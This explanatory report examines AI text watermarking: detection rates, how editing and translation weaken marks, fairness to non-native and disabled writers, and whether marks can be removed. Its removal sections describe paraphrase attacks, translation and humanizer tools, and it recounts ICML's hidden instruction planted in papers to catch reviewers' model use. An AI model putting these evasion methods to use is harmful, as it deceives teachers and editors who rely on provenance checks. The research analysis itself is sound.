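A 500-token text lightly edited by AI has a z-score of about 0.4, well within the range of chance. A fully generated text of the same length scores about 8.9. At the usual threshold of z > 4, the detector would flag the fully generated text almost every time and a half-generated one about two times in three.

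Light editing becomes easier to detect as a document gets longer. If a model chose 5% of the words in a 20,000-token document, roughly the length of a master's thesis, the expected z-score is 2.8. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags scores above 2.33, so it would flag about 69% of such theses. The stricter threshold of 4 would reduce this to about 12%.

A z-score of 2.8 could therefore come from a lightly edited thesis or from a 200-token paragraph that is half machine-written. An examiner who knows the length could try to estimate the model's share by dividing z by 0.4√T. Even if the formula were exactly right, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points at 500 tokens and 3.5 points at 20,000.

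She would also have to know how often the model's own tokens were green, which depends on how much choice the model had. If they were green only 60% of the time, every score in the table would halve. A 500-token text with a score of 4.5 could be half machine-written on a subject that leaves plenty of choice, or entirely machine-written on a more predictable one. The detector can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the overall surplus of green tokens.

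The formula also simplifies by treating tokens as independent and assuming that the model has the same freedom in choosing every word. If the 5% of words changed in the thesis are mostly corrections that left the model little choice, and only 55% of the changed words are green, the expected score falls from 2.8 to 0.7.

The formula also assumes that the person's own words carry no signal, which isn't quite true when a model copies them out. In one round of Google's tournament, a word to which the model gives a 99% probability has an expected bit of 0.505 instead of 0.5. Over 20,000 tokens, this surplus gives a score of about 1.4, even though the model changes only about one word in a hundred. Over 500 tokens, it gives only about 0.2.

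### How textGrain marks a text

OpenAI's textGrain makes the connection between freedom and marking explicit through its entropy budget, the share of each token's entropy that the key may use. Like Google's tournament, it keeps each word's average probability unchanged. Sander and colleagues and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with pseudorandom numbers, giving each block a row.
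2. It adds up the model's probabilities within each block and spreads them across the columns, so that every column has the same total. It puts as much probability as the budget allows in the cells with high numbers.
3. The key selects a column. The program draws a block at random using the probabilities in that column, then draws a token from the block using the model's own relative probabilities.

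This version of the weather example has two blocks and two columns. "Grey" and "gloomy" share a block with a total probability of 65%, and "overcast" and "cloudy" share the other, with 35%. The key happens to favour the "grey" block in column 1 and the "overcast" block in column 2. The table shows the chance of drawing the "grey" block.

| Budget | If the key selects column 1 | If the key selects column 2 | Average |
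|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| About 4% of the entropy | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| About 30% of the entropy | 100% | 30% | 65% |

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the table and finds the selected column for each token. It then looks up the number in that column, in the row for the token's block. High numbers turn up more often in marked text, which raises the text's combined score.

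When a model copies a person's sentence, the entropy and any fraction of it are close to zero, so textGrain leaves almost no mark on the copied words.

### Detection rates for textGrain

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's test results. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

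The difference between subjects makes it harder to recognise editing. A weak watermark score on a mathematics essay may mean only that the subject left few word choices that could carry the mark, while the same score on a psychology essay is better evidence that a person chose many of the words. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

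Sander and colleagues at Meta also tested textGrain, on answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. They detected 89% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than OpenAI's target. Detection rates depend on the model, the subjects and the watermark's settings, so their higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's result was wrong.

The way a company runs its model can also weaken the mark. Many providers save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, replacing those it rejects. Some watermarking methods leave the replacements unmarked or mark them with another key. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, replacements made up about a third of the text.

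When replacements used a separate key, detection fell from 89% to 67% for textGrain and from 89% to 50% for Google's tournament. OpenAI's own procedure for textGrain kept the rate at 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta's TextSeal2 dropped only from 91% to 89%. A text written entirely by a model can therefore score the same as one partly written by a person, only because of how the provider's software saved time.

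The theory also suggests that textGrain is harder to find in edited text. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* treats an edited text as a mixture in which only some positions keep the mark. When the model has plenty of choice for each word, detection requires the number of surviving marked tokens to grow faster than the square root of the text's length, which also appears in the z formula.

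More of the mark must survive for detection to work when the text is more predictable. Suppose the text has length n, the mark survives in a share n^−p of positions, and the model's chance of not choosing its most likely word is n^−q. Detecting textGrain requires p + q < ½, at least when its table has a fixed number of columns. Aaronson's rule requires only 2p + q < 1.

For a 10,000-token text in which the model chooses a word other than the most likely one about 16% of the time, q is 0.2. The boundary is then about 630 surviving tokens for textGrain and 250 for Aaronson's rule. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing the methods than for estimating exactly how many words an editor could change. The difference comes from textGrain's use of a fixed number of columns and is not an unavoidable result of an entropy budget.

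### When a person edits last

OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, according to Rijo. A text that is still three-quarters machine-written usually keeps much less than three-quarters of its mark, because the mark on each word depends on both the key and the words before it.

In Google's scheme, each score depends on five tokens in a row. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% of the original scores remain (0.75⁵). If the replaced tokens are all in one continuous stretch, nearly 75% remain.

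If scores follow a bell curve, an 80% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an average z-score of about 3.2. Scattered changes would cut the average to about 0.75, and the detector would then flag roughly 6% of passages. With one continuous change, the average would be about 2.4 and the detector would flag about 52%. OpenAI's 17% is closer to the 6% estimated for scattered changes, though textGrain may use a different context length.

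A model that edits a person's draft writes out the whole passage again and chooses each new word based on the same preceding words that the detector will use, so it doesn't cause this damage. If it freely chooses three-quarters of the tokens and copies the rest, all its choices still count towards detection, and the expected detection rate is again about 52%.

Two students could hand in essays with the same proportion of machine-chosen words. One wrote her own draft and had a model rephrase most of it, while the other generated his essay and changed about every fourth word by hand. The detector is much more likely to flag her essay than his, even though she did more of the work.

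Translation has a similar problem, because the mark depends on which tool translates last. A person's essay carries Claude's mark if Claude translates it into English, but an essay Claude wrote may lose the mark if someone translates it with another tool. Anthropic's support page lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation and mixing with other writing among the reasons a detector might miss text from Claude.

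### Finding the marked passage

A single score for a whole document can also hide a generated passage. If a student pastes 500 generated tokens into a 5,000-token essay, the expected z is only 2.8 for the whole essay, compared with 8.9 for the pasted passage alone.

TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues released in 2026, searches a document for watermarked passages. It tests stretches of different sizes and picks out separate regions that match the key. It found marked passages with confidence when they made up about a tenth of the document, while tests of the whole text failed.

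Searching many stretches makes a chance match more likely, so the detector needs stronger evidence from each one. If it tests 1,000 stretches and the risk of any false match is to stay at or below 1%, the probability of a false match in each one must be no more than 1 in 100,000. That corresponds to a z of about 4.3, which the pasted passage would easily exceed.

The search helps separate some kinds of editing from writing. Suppose a model supplied the same 500 tokens as small changes spread evenly through the essay instead of as one pasted passage. Any 500-token stretch would contain about 50 of them, and its expected score would be only 0.9, too low to show up clearly as the pasted passage would.

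Locating the watermark doesn't distinguish editing from writing when the editing is concentrated in one place. A researcher might write a paper herself and ask a model to rewrite only the abstract, which she found hardest to express in English. TextSeal could correctly identify the abstract as the watermarked part, but an abstract the model wrote from scratch would look the same. A journal editor would at least know which passage to ask about.

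TextSeal can also give more weight to words where the writer seems to have had a choice. A second model estimates the entropy at each token, or how unpredictable it is. The most predictable token gets a weight of 0.1 and the least predictable gets 1, which keeps words that almost any writer would have chosen from obscuring the evidence of a watermark.

These estimates might be a better clue to editing than the score alone. With Aaronson's rule, on which TextSeal builds, a fully generated 500-token text with an average entropy of about 1.44 bits per token should have an expected surplus of at least 322. The standard deviation in unmarked text is about 22. A surplus of 30 would suggest the model had not freely chosen most of the words.

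The clue has limits, because the second model doesn't see the original prompt. A translation can seem full of free choices to a reader who has only the English version, even though the Polish original ruled many of them out. A generated essay that someone later reworded could also have an unusually small surplus. The estimate may help show how much of the mark is present, but not how the text came to have that amount.

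### What a flag says about an essay

A teacher who receives a flag also has to consider how many students use a model. For example, a detector might check 1,000 short exam essays of about 200 tokens each, finding 80% of the generated ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. This example assumes for now that every essay is either fully generated or written without a model.

If 20% of 1,000 essays are generated, the detector flags 160 of those 200 and 8 of the other 800, so a flag is right about 95% of the time (160/168). If only 2% are generated, it flags 16 of those 20 and about 10 of the other 980, so a flag is right only about 62% of the time (16/26).

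Published error rates for edited essays are scarce, but the mixed-text formula gives a rough estimate. A fully generated essay in this example has an average z of about 3.2, so an essay in which the model chose half the words should average about 1.6. The detector would flag about 23% of such essays.

The next table shows the proportion of flagged essays that would be fully generated if students wrote 300 of the 1,000 essays themselves and had a model edit them.

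| What the model did to the 300 edited essays | Edited essays flagged | If 2% of all essays are generated | If 20% are generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 5% of the words | About 5 | 59% | 94% |
| Chose half the words | About 69 | 17% | 68% |
| Chose every word, as in translation | About 240 | 6% | 40% |

Proofreading hardly changes the result, but rephrasing and translation change it a lot. In the middle row, where 2% of essays are generated, only about one in six flagged essays is fully generated, though a model chose some of the words in about 93% of the flagged essays.

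A stricter threshold can reduce this problem. In the same case, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 4 would increase the share of flagged essays that were fully generated from 17% to about 63%. But the detector would then find only about 4 of the 20 generated essays. It also wouldn't separate generated essays from translated ones, which have similar scores.

Longer essays make a yes-or-no flag worse at telling editing from writing. At 2,000 tokens, the expected z-score would be about 10 for a fully generated essay and 5 for one that a model half rewrote. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag nearly all essays of both kinds. If 2% of the essays were fully generated and another 30% were half rewritten, only about 6% of the flagged essays would be fully generated.

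The scores would be much more useful at that length, because chance usually moves a score by only about 1, so 5 and 10 are far apart. A teacher could compare the scores of essays on the same subject, although a high score still wouldn't show whether AI had written an essay or translated it. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, so the teacher wouldn't see the scores.

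## Are non-native and other assisted writers penalised?

Students who write in a second language have particular reason to worry about being flagged. Critics say that detectors mistake these students' English for AI text, that the students need more help from models and so their writing carries stronger watermarks, and that readers think less of them when they learn about the help. The best-known study in this debate supports only the first complaint, and it tested style-based detectors, not watermarks.

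### Mistaking people for machines

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

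Detectors probably flag second-language writers more often because these writers often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text predictable. Models also tend to write predictable text, so many detectors treat low perplexity (few unexpected words) as a sign of a machine. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by asking ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary. The share flagged fell to 12%, so a student could lower her risk of being flagged by having ChatGPT rewrite her essay. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

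The samples were small. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and the American ones from a dataset of school assessments, so the two groups differed in age and essay topic as well as first language. Most of the detectors also measured predictability with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing two versions of the same text. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works. The table gives results for five of the 13 detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, so nearly every flag is a mistake.

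| Detector | Flagged as first written | Flagged after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Authors who paid for a human editor were more likely than those who didn't to be flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, but less than half as likely to be flagged by MAGE. A detector may flag every manuscript because its threshold is useless for academic prose, not because it is biased against non-native writers. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their error rates don't show whether non-native writers fare worse.

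Commercial detectors did much better in a 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, summarised in the online training module *A flag is not a verdict*. Three of the four tools gave no false positives on 40 papers that non-native graduate students had written before 2019. With so few papers, their true rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below 61%. The papers were also long, which may explain part of the difference. Turnitin, which sells one of the tools, has reported that its false positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

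Some universities have still handled these tools badly. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports on complaints to the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales. In July 2025, the ombudsman published four cases of students accused of using AI. Three involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman fully or partly upheld three of the four complaints. In one case, the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Four selected cases can't show how often universities make such mistakes.

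### Why a watermark test is different

A watermark detector checks for a pattern set by a key, not for a writing style, so text that a student writes without a model matches the pattern only by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made this argument when they introduced the green list. They wanted false positives to be unlikely however a person writes, and they named non-native speakers among the people other detectors put at risk.

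Zhao and colleagues tested their watermark detector on Liang's TOEFL essays in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023). The essays scored well below the flagging threshold of z = 6. This was a demanding test because the watermark uses a single green list for the whole text instead of a new one after each word. A writer with a small vocabulary repeats the same words, and if many of them are green, her score rises. In a 200-token essay with 50 words used four times each, the standard deviation of the green count would be about 14, compared with 7 if no word were repeated. A watermark that scores each word together with the words before it, as Google's does, largely avoids this problem.

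Liang and colleagues suggested that watermarking might improve on detectors that rely on perplexity, and they seem to be right for people who write without a model.

### How corrections leave a "digital accent"

A student's risk of being penalised changes when she lets a model correct her English. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie examined 1,500 TOEFL essays at three levels of AI assistance and warned that watermarks could give non-native writers a "digital accent". The published abstract has no figures, but a related study does.

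In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small models edit 8,884 TOEFL essays and 385 essays by native speakers. The instructions ranged from correcting only spelling and grammar to expanding the student's text into a full essay. In one comparison using Aaronson's watermark, a detector with a 5% threshold flagged 4% of the essays when no model had edited them and 25.5% after the model had corrected their grammar.

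The same instruction also left a stronger mark on the non-native essays, because the model changed more of their text. A learner's essay may need thirty corrections where a native speaker's needs three, and the model can often correct a learner's sentence in several ways.

A model with a watermark had edited these essays, so the flags were correct about its involvement. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the difference as one in false positives on unwatermarked text.

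Xie and colleagues propose that teachers compare each new essay with essays by students who followed the same rules. Suppose a teacher has 99 such essays, and three have a watermark at least as strong as the new essay's. The new essay's result is (1 + 3)/(1 + 99) = 4%, so the teacher would flag it at a 5% limit. A new student who follows the rules has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, if she resembles the earlier students.

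That guarantee fails when most of the comparison essays are by native speakers. In the next table, the comparison group has 385 native essays and 30 non-native ones. The adjusted column gives results for a test that puts more weight on scores typical of non-native writers. The last column shows how many heavily expanded essays the adjusted test still catches.

| Help the teacher allows | Non-native students wrongly flagged | After adjustment | Expanded essays caught |
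|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar only | 11.8% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Grammar and awkward sentences | 12.1% | 6.8% | 99.7% |
| Rephrasing for clarity within paragraphs | 9.1% | 5.7% | 97.5% |
| Improving the logical flow | 7.7% | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| Making the essay clearer and more readable | 4.7% | 4.0% | 90.6% |
| Smoother transitions | 8.5% | 6.4% | 84.6% |

Non-native students do worst under the two strictest rules, probably because a model that may only correct errors changes little in a good essay by a native speaker, while a model that may improve readability rewrites everyone's sentences. If a teacher allows only grammar corrections, about 12 in 100 non-native students who obey the rule would still be flagged, against a target of 5.

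The adjustment helps, but it would be hard to use in a school. The teacher needs to know each student's language background, which raises privacy concerns, and she needs a numerical score, which OpenAI's detector doesn't give. She also needs enough essays by non-native writers. If she compared a student with only 15 others, the lowest possible result would be 1/16, or 6.25%, so she could never flag anyone at a 5% limit.

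A stricter threshold would protect most students but could make non-native writers a larger share of those still flagged. Suppose a model chooses 5% of the words in a native speaker's 400-token essay and 20% in a non-native speaker's. With the green list from the earlier mixed-text example, their expected z-scores are 0.4 and 1.6. At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags about 11% of the native essays and 48% of the non-native ones. At z > 4, it flags about 0.02% and 0.8%, so the non-native essays go from being four or five times as likely to be flagged to about 50 times as likely.

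The size of the gap with current models is uncertain. Xie and colleagues used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and a better model might stick more closely to an instruction to correct only errors. The native and non-native essays also covered different topics, much as in Liang's study. And the researchers edited each finished essay once, while students often go back to a model several times as they write.

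### Who uses the help, and what they gain

Non-native writers also seem to use models more often. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers from mostly non-native-speaking countries are model-assisted, compared with 37% elsewhere. If a detector flagged 12% of the assisted papers in the first group and 5% in the second, it would flag about 86 of every 1,000 papers in the first group and 19 of every 1,000 in the second. These flagging rates come from student essays, so the calculation only illustrates how the effects of more frequent use and stronger marks multiply.

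Non-native speakers may lose more than native speakers by following advice to avoid watermarked models. Bologa's article for CEPA cites a Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students in which AI cut average writing time by 65% and improved the writing, with larger gains for students who used English as a second language. OpenAI gave the burden on non-native speakers as one reason for withholding its text watermark in 2024.

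Using generative AI is now normal among British undergraduates, whatever their first language. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a 2026 survey in which 94% used it for assessed work. Only 12% put generated text directly into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. Most students who use AI therefore use it in other ways, which may still leave a watermark in their work.

### Writers with disabilities

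There is much less evidence about disabled writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested the claim that detectors are more likely to flag autistic people's writing. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with similar kinds of posts. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

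The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with every post cut to exactly 300 words. The detector still flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums, compared with 1.2% of the other posts, or about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Low perplexity, the explanation for non-native essays, doesn't fit here because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. Chambers and Kelley had to guess who was autistic from where people posted. This was another style-based detector, so the result provides little evidence about watermarks.

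For writers with dyslexia, the strength of the watermark should depend on how much help they need from a model. Correcting spelling would leave almost no mark, while turning dictated notes into sentences would leave a full one. Xie and colleagues mention that scores might differ for students with disabilities, but their experiments compare only native and non-native speakers.

False accusations may also fall unevenly for reasons unrelated to language or disability. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for their assignments. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and teachers' suspicions may have contributed to the accusations as much as any software did.

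### Detection in other languages

How well a watermark works in Polish matters to a Polish researcher only when she writes in Polish, because text she writes in English is tested as English. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks in 11 languages on three open-weight models, using about 200,000 pairs of marked and unmarked texts. The languages ranged from English and Dutch to Hindi, Turkish and Japanese, but didn't include Polish.

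When the models continued a given sentence, Google's SynthID-Text watermark was detectable almost every time in every language. Detection varied more between languages when chat versions of the models answered questions that native speakers had written. The table shows the share of watermarked answers, each at most 200 tokens long, that were detected at an overall false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | SynthID-Text, average | SynthID-Text, worst language | Green list, average | Green list, worst language |
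|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 91% | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 42% | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 79% | 69% | 51% |

No language was always the worst, and English wasn't always the best. With one green-list method on Qwen, detection was 82% in Hindi and 17% in English. The gaps tended to follow language families, such as Romance or Germanic, more closely than chance would explain. But six of the eight families had only one language each. The Turkic result, for example, comes only from Turkish.

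When detection is weak in a language, readers and teachers find less of the machine-written text, but writers who use a model for editing are also less likely to be flagged. A company that raised detection in Turkish to the English level would help Turkish readers identify machine-written text, but it would also flag more Turkish writers who use a model for editing.

A single threshold for all languages could harm even people who write without a model. A 1% false positive rate across 11 equally common languages is an average, and if every error fell in one language, that language's rate would be 11%. A shared threshold can also make a detector miss marked text. With one method on Gemma, the detector found no marked text in any language, although marked texts nearly always scored higher than unmarked ones. Some unmarked texts had drifted out of the requested language and scored unusually high,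 which raised the shared threshold. Separate thresholds for each language raised average detection to 80%.

The effect on text quality also varied by language, and English never lost the most on the audit's measures. SynthID-Text was one of the two methods that changed the text most. This is hard to reconcile with the same group's later English tests, in which the watermark changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. Those tests used other models and included a second unmarked run as a control. It is still unclear whether deployed watermarks reduce quality more for speakers of some languages than for others.

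### What readers think of the writer

An accurate flag can still hurt a writer if readers respect her less for having had help. Schilke and Reimann tested a version of this in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), with 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, designers and others who either admitted using AI or didn't mention it. Participants consistently trusted them less when they admitted it, whether the admission was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the admission didn't remove the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants with a favourable view of technology.

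Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. A watermark flag is more like that exposure than like an author's own disclosure. An author who tells her editor that a model polished her English may therefore lose less trust than one whose editor finds the watermark first. But she still loses more than an author who says nothing and is never caught, which gives honest writers a reason not to disclose.

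In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong and colleagues tested whether the penalty for disclosing help from AI depends on who the author is. They had 1,970 people rate the same human-written news article, varying the author's race and gender and whether a note disclosed help from AI. People rated the article lower with the note, and the penalty didn't clearly depend on the author's race or gender. Language models rated the article higher when it appeared under the name of a woman or a Black author, but only without the note. This could matter where employers use models to screen applications.

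Neither study varied the author's first language. Readers might be more forgiving of a non-native author who had a model correct her grammar, because the reason is obvious, or they might suspect that the model had done much more. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters thought more highly of human-written letters, which suggests that polished letters lose some of their credit when they are written with a model.

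Writers suspected of using AI can lose book deals. *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?* (Chakrabarty, 2026) mentions an author who lost a $2 million deal over accusations of AI use, and a novel, *Shy Girl*, that its publisher Hachette cancelled. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026), an NPR report, describes writers who say editors' detection tools falsely flagged their work and who don't know what triggered the result. These disputes are about whether a machine wrote the text, so they don't show how an editor would treat a non-native novelist who openly had a model correct her grammar.

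### Whether a reliable mark could protect them

Supporters of watermarking can reply that non-native writers already face detectors, and that a watermark would at least be more accurate. Their case is strong for people who write without a model. According to Do, Vanderbilt University applied Turnitin's stated 1% false positive rate to the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year. That came to about 750 wrongly flagged papers, and the university switched the tool off. A green-list test at z > 4 would wrongly flag about two of 75,000 papers written without a model.

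Turnitin still says it tests to keep false positives below 1%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. It also doesn't report scores below 20%, which should spare some students who had only a little help.

The protection works only if schools use the watermark test instead of the weaker style-based detectors. A clean watermark result doesn't clear a student, so a suspicious teacher may also run a style-based detector, which exposes the student to the errors of both tests.

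This argument is much less help to a student who lets a model correct her grammar. The best style-based detectors now make few mistakes with non-native English, and Mowshowitz says Pangram rarely flags light edits. A sensitive watermark test could be worse for her than Pangram, though still better than the detectors Liang tested in 2023. Meyer, who grew up speaking Spanish and uses Claude to find tangled sentences, worries less about the technology than about schools and employers. He argues that they punished people based on unreliable detectors and may treat a watermark flag as proof too.

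As of September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found no published results by language or user group for any deployed watermark. A company could start by collecting drafts of the same assignment from native speakers, non-native speakers and writers with dyslexia, then having its own model edit them all under the same instructions. It would then report how often its detector flagged each group's drafts before and after editing. About 250 essays per group would usually be enough to tell a 12% flagging rate from a 5% one, though a strict threshold would require many more.

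Researchers could test readers' reactions by showing editors or employers the same text with no notice, with a watermark flag, or with a flag and the author's explanation that a model had corrected her English. They could also vary the author's stated first language to see whether readers penalise non-native writers more. Universities would also have to publish how many flagged native and non-native students they accused and how many they later cleared, since only they know what happens after a flag.

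## Is marking worth having if it can be removed?

Aaronson calls removal the central technical drawback of watermarking schemes like his. Someone who generates a whole essay can remove its watermark by rewriting it thoroughly or having another tool translate it, while a student who only wanted help with her English may not know her essay has one. In a short text, smaller changes can be enough. OpenAI found that changing a quarter of the words cut its detection rate to 17%.

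Watermarks mostly survive light edits but not a full rewrite. How much editing it takes to remove one depends on the length of the text and the detector's threshold. During the August dispute, some users called Claude's watermark useless because it was so easy to remove, while others complained that they could never escape it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that these complaints can't both be true and that published tests contradict both.

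### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, no watermark that preserves the text's quality can be "strong". A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the text clearly worse. The proof doesn't rule out "weak" watermarks, which withstand only certain changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words.

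The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did. Judging a text is usually easier than writing one, and he could even ask the watermarked model to grade it. The second assumption is that he can make small random changes, that a fair share of them preserve the text's quality, and that a long series of them can lead to almost any other good answer.

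According to the proof, a detector that rarely flags human writing must leave most of the possible good answers to a prompt unflagged, so the watermarked ones are a small group. The attacker starts with a watermarked answer and changes it repeatedly, keeping only the changes that don't lower its quality. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, and the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

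His final text may differ in meaning from the original. That is acceptable to a student who wants a good grade and could get it with a different essay, but not to a novelist who cares about her exact sentences. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but then the text can't carry a watermark either.

Zhang and colleagues tested removal on three watermarks from 2023, using the small model Llama 2 7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, and to 1.5 and 0.7 for the other two. All three final scores are below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after and slightly preferred the originals. On a scale from −1 to +1, its scores averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, counting only the successful attacks.

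The theorem doesn't show how many changes a particular essay would need, or how many people would bother to make them. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) describes its attack as neither perfect nor very efficient. Edelman, Zhang and Barak expect attacks to improve as models do, because better models judge quality better but don't make watermarks easier to embed. They advise regulators to be realistic about what watermarks can do. Aaronson is hopeful about newer "semantic" watermarks, which work on the concepts in a text rather than its individual tokens and may be much harder to remove. But they have no theoretical guarantee, and he accepts that the theorem probably applies to them too.

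Barak says in a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, that weak watermarks "can still be useful for several applications". One application listed in his paper with Zhang is making it more expensive or inconvenient to cheat on assignments. How useful that is depends on what ordinary users do.

### Whether people bother to hide

Critics such as Padolsey and Gruber expect that deceivers will remove the mark and that it will therefore mostly catch honest users. Danylo Yakymenko, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, writes that watermarks "don’t stop any real criminals".

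Mowshowitz replies that people could already evade Pangram by checking their text and rewriting it until it passed, yet "approximately no one does". He gives no count. He also argues that removing a watermark shows a guilty conscience, so a cheat who was caught doing it would be in a worse position. But removal doesn't always show guilt. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan their work and rewrite suspicious passages, because they fear a false accusation.

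The best evidence for Mowshowitz's view comes from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how they checked reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They hid an instruction in each submitted paper for any model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

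The hidden-phrase trick was easy to get around, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It still caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. These were machine-learning researchers who had promised not to use a model, so they had the knowledge and the motive to hide their use of one. But nobody knows how many others used a model undetected, so the result doesn't give an evasion rate. It also concerns hidden phrases, which are cruder than a statistical watermark.

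Surveys of students are harder to interpret, because a student might edit generated text to hide its source or only to improve it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 25% of 1,054 British undergraduates had edited generated text before using it in assessed work, and 17% had edited it with a digital tool. A preprint described in Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* concludes that most students who use AI are honest most of the time and try to avoid submitting its direct output. If so, there are fewer cheats to catch with a watermark, but many students already rewrite generated text for other reasons.

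The market for "humanizers", which reword AI text so that detectors miss it, is evidence against Mowshowitz's argument. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one of these services advertises more than 22 million users, and style-based detectors miss most of its output. That figure doesn't show how many people use the service regularly or what they use it for, but it suggests many people will try to evade detection if a tool does the rewording for them.

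These tools can also damage the text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) checked 363 texts from commercial humanizers and found that every tool altered quotations, numbers or names in a large share of its texts. Most of the changes were to quotations, but for 10 of the 11 tools, changes to numbers and names alone exceeded the audit's 20% limit. A student who uses one without rechecking her facts risks handing in an essay with invented quotations.

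Marks are often missing even when users do nothing to remove them. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images on X made with an OpenAI model. Only 36 (18%) carried Google's SynthID image watermark, mainly because OpenAI was still introducing it. None had C2PA metadata, because X removes it from uploads. The detector flagged none of the 200 real images in the same test.

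On this evidence, a fair number of people won't remove a watermark even when they have good reason to. But few schools can test for one yet, and more students may start removing watermarks once they know someone who was caught.

### Who is left among the flagged

Evasion also changes who gets flagged. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in a 200-token answer: 120 pass off generated text as their own, and 370 write their own answers and have a model edit them. The proportions come from Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, in which 12% had put generated text directly into assessed work and 37% had used AI to enhance or edit their writing. The survey doesn't show how many do either in a single assignment, so the numbers are only illustrative.

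The detector flags 80% of the generated answers that still have their watermark. By the earlier estimates for mixed texts, it flags about 1.5% of edited answers if the model chose 5% of the words, and 23% if the model chose half. The last two columns show what share of the flagged students are assisted writers. They leave out the roughly five students the detector would flag by chance.

| Deceivers who remove the mark | Deceivers flagged | Assisted share, 5% of words | Assisted share, half the words |
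|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6% | 47% |
| A quarter | 72 | 7% | 54% |
| Half | 48 | 10% | 64% |
| Nine in ten | 10 | 37% | 90% |

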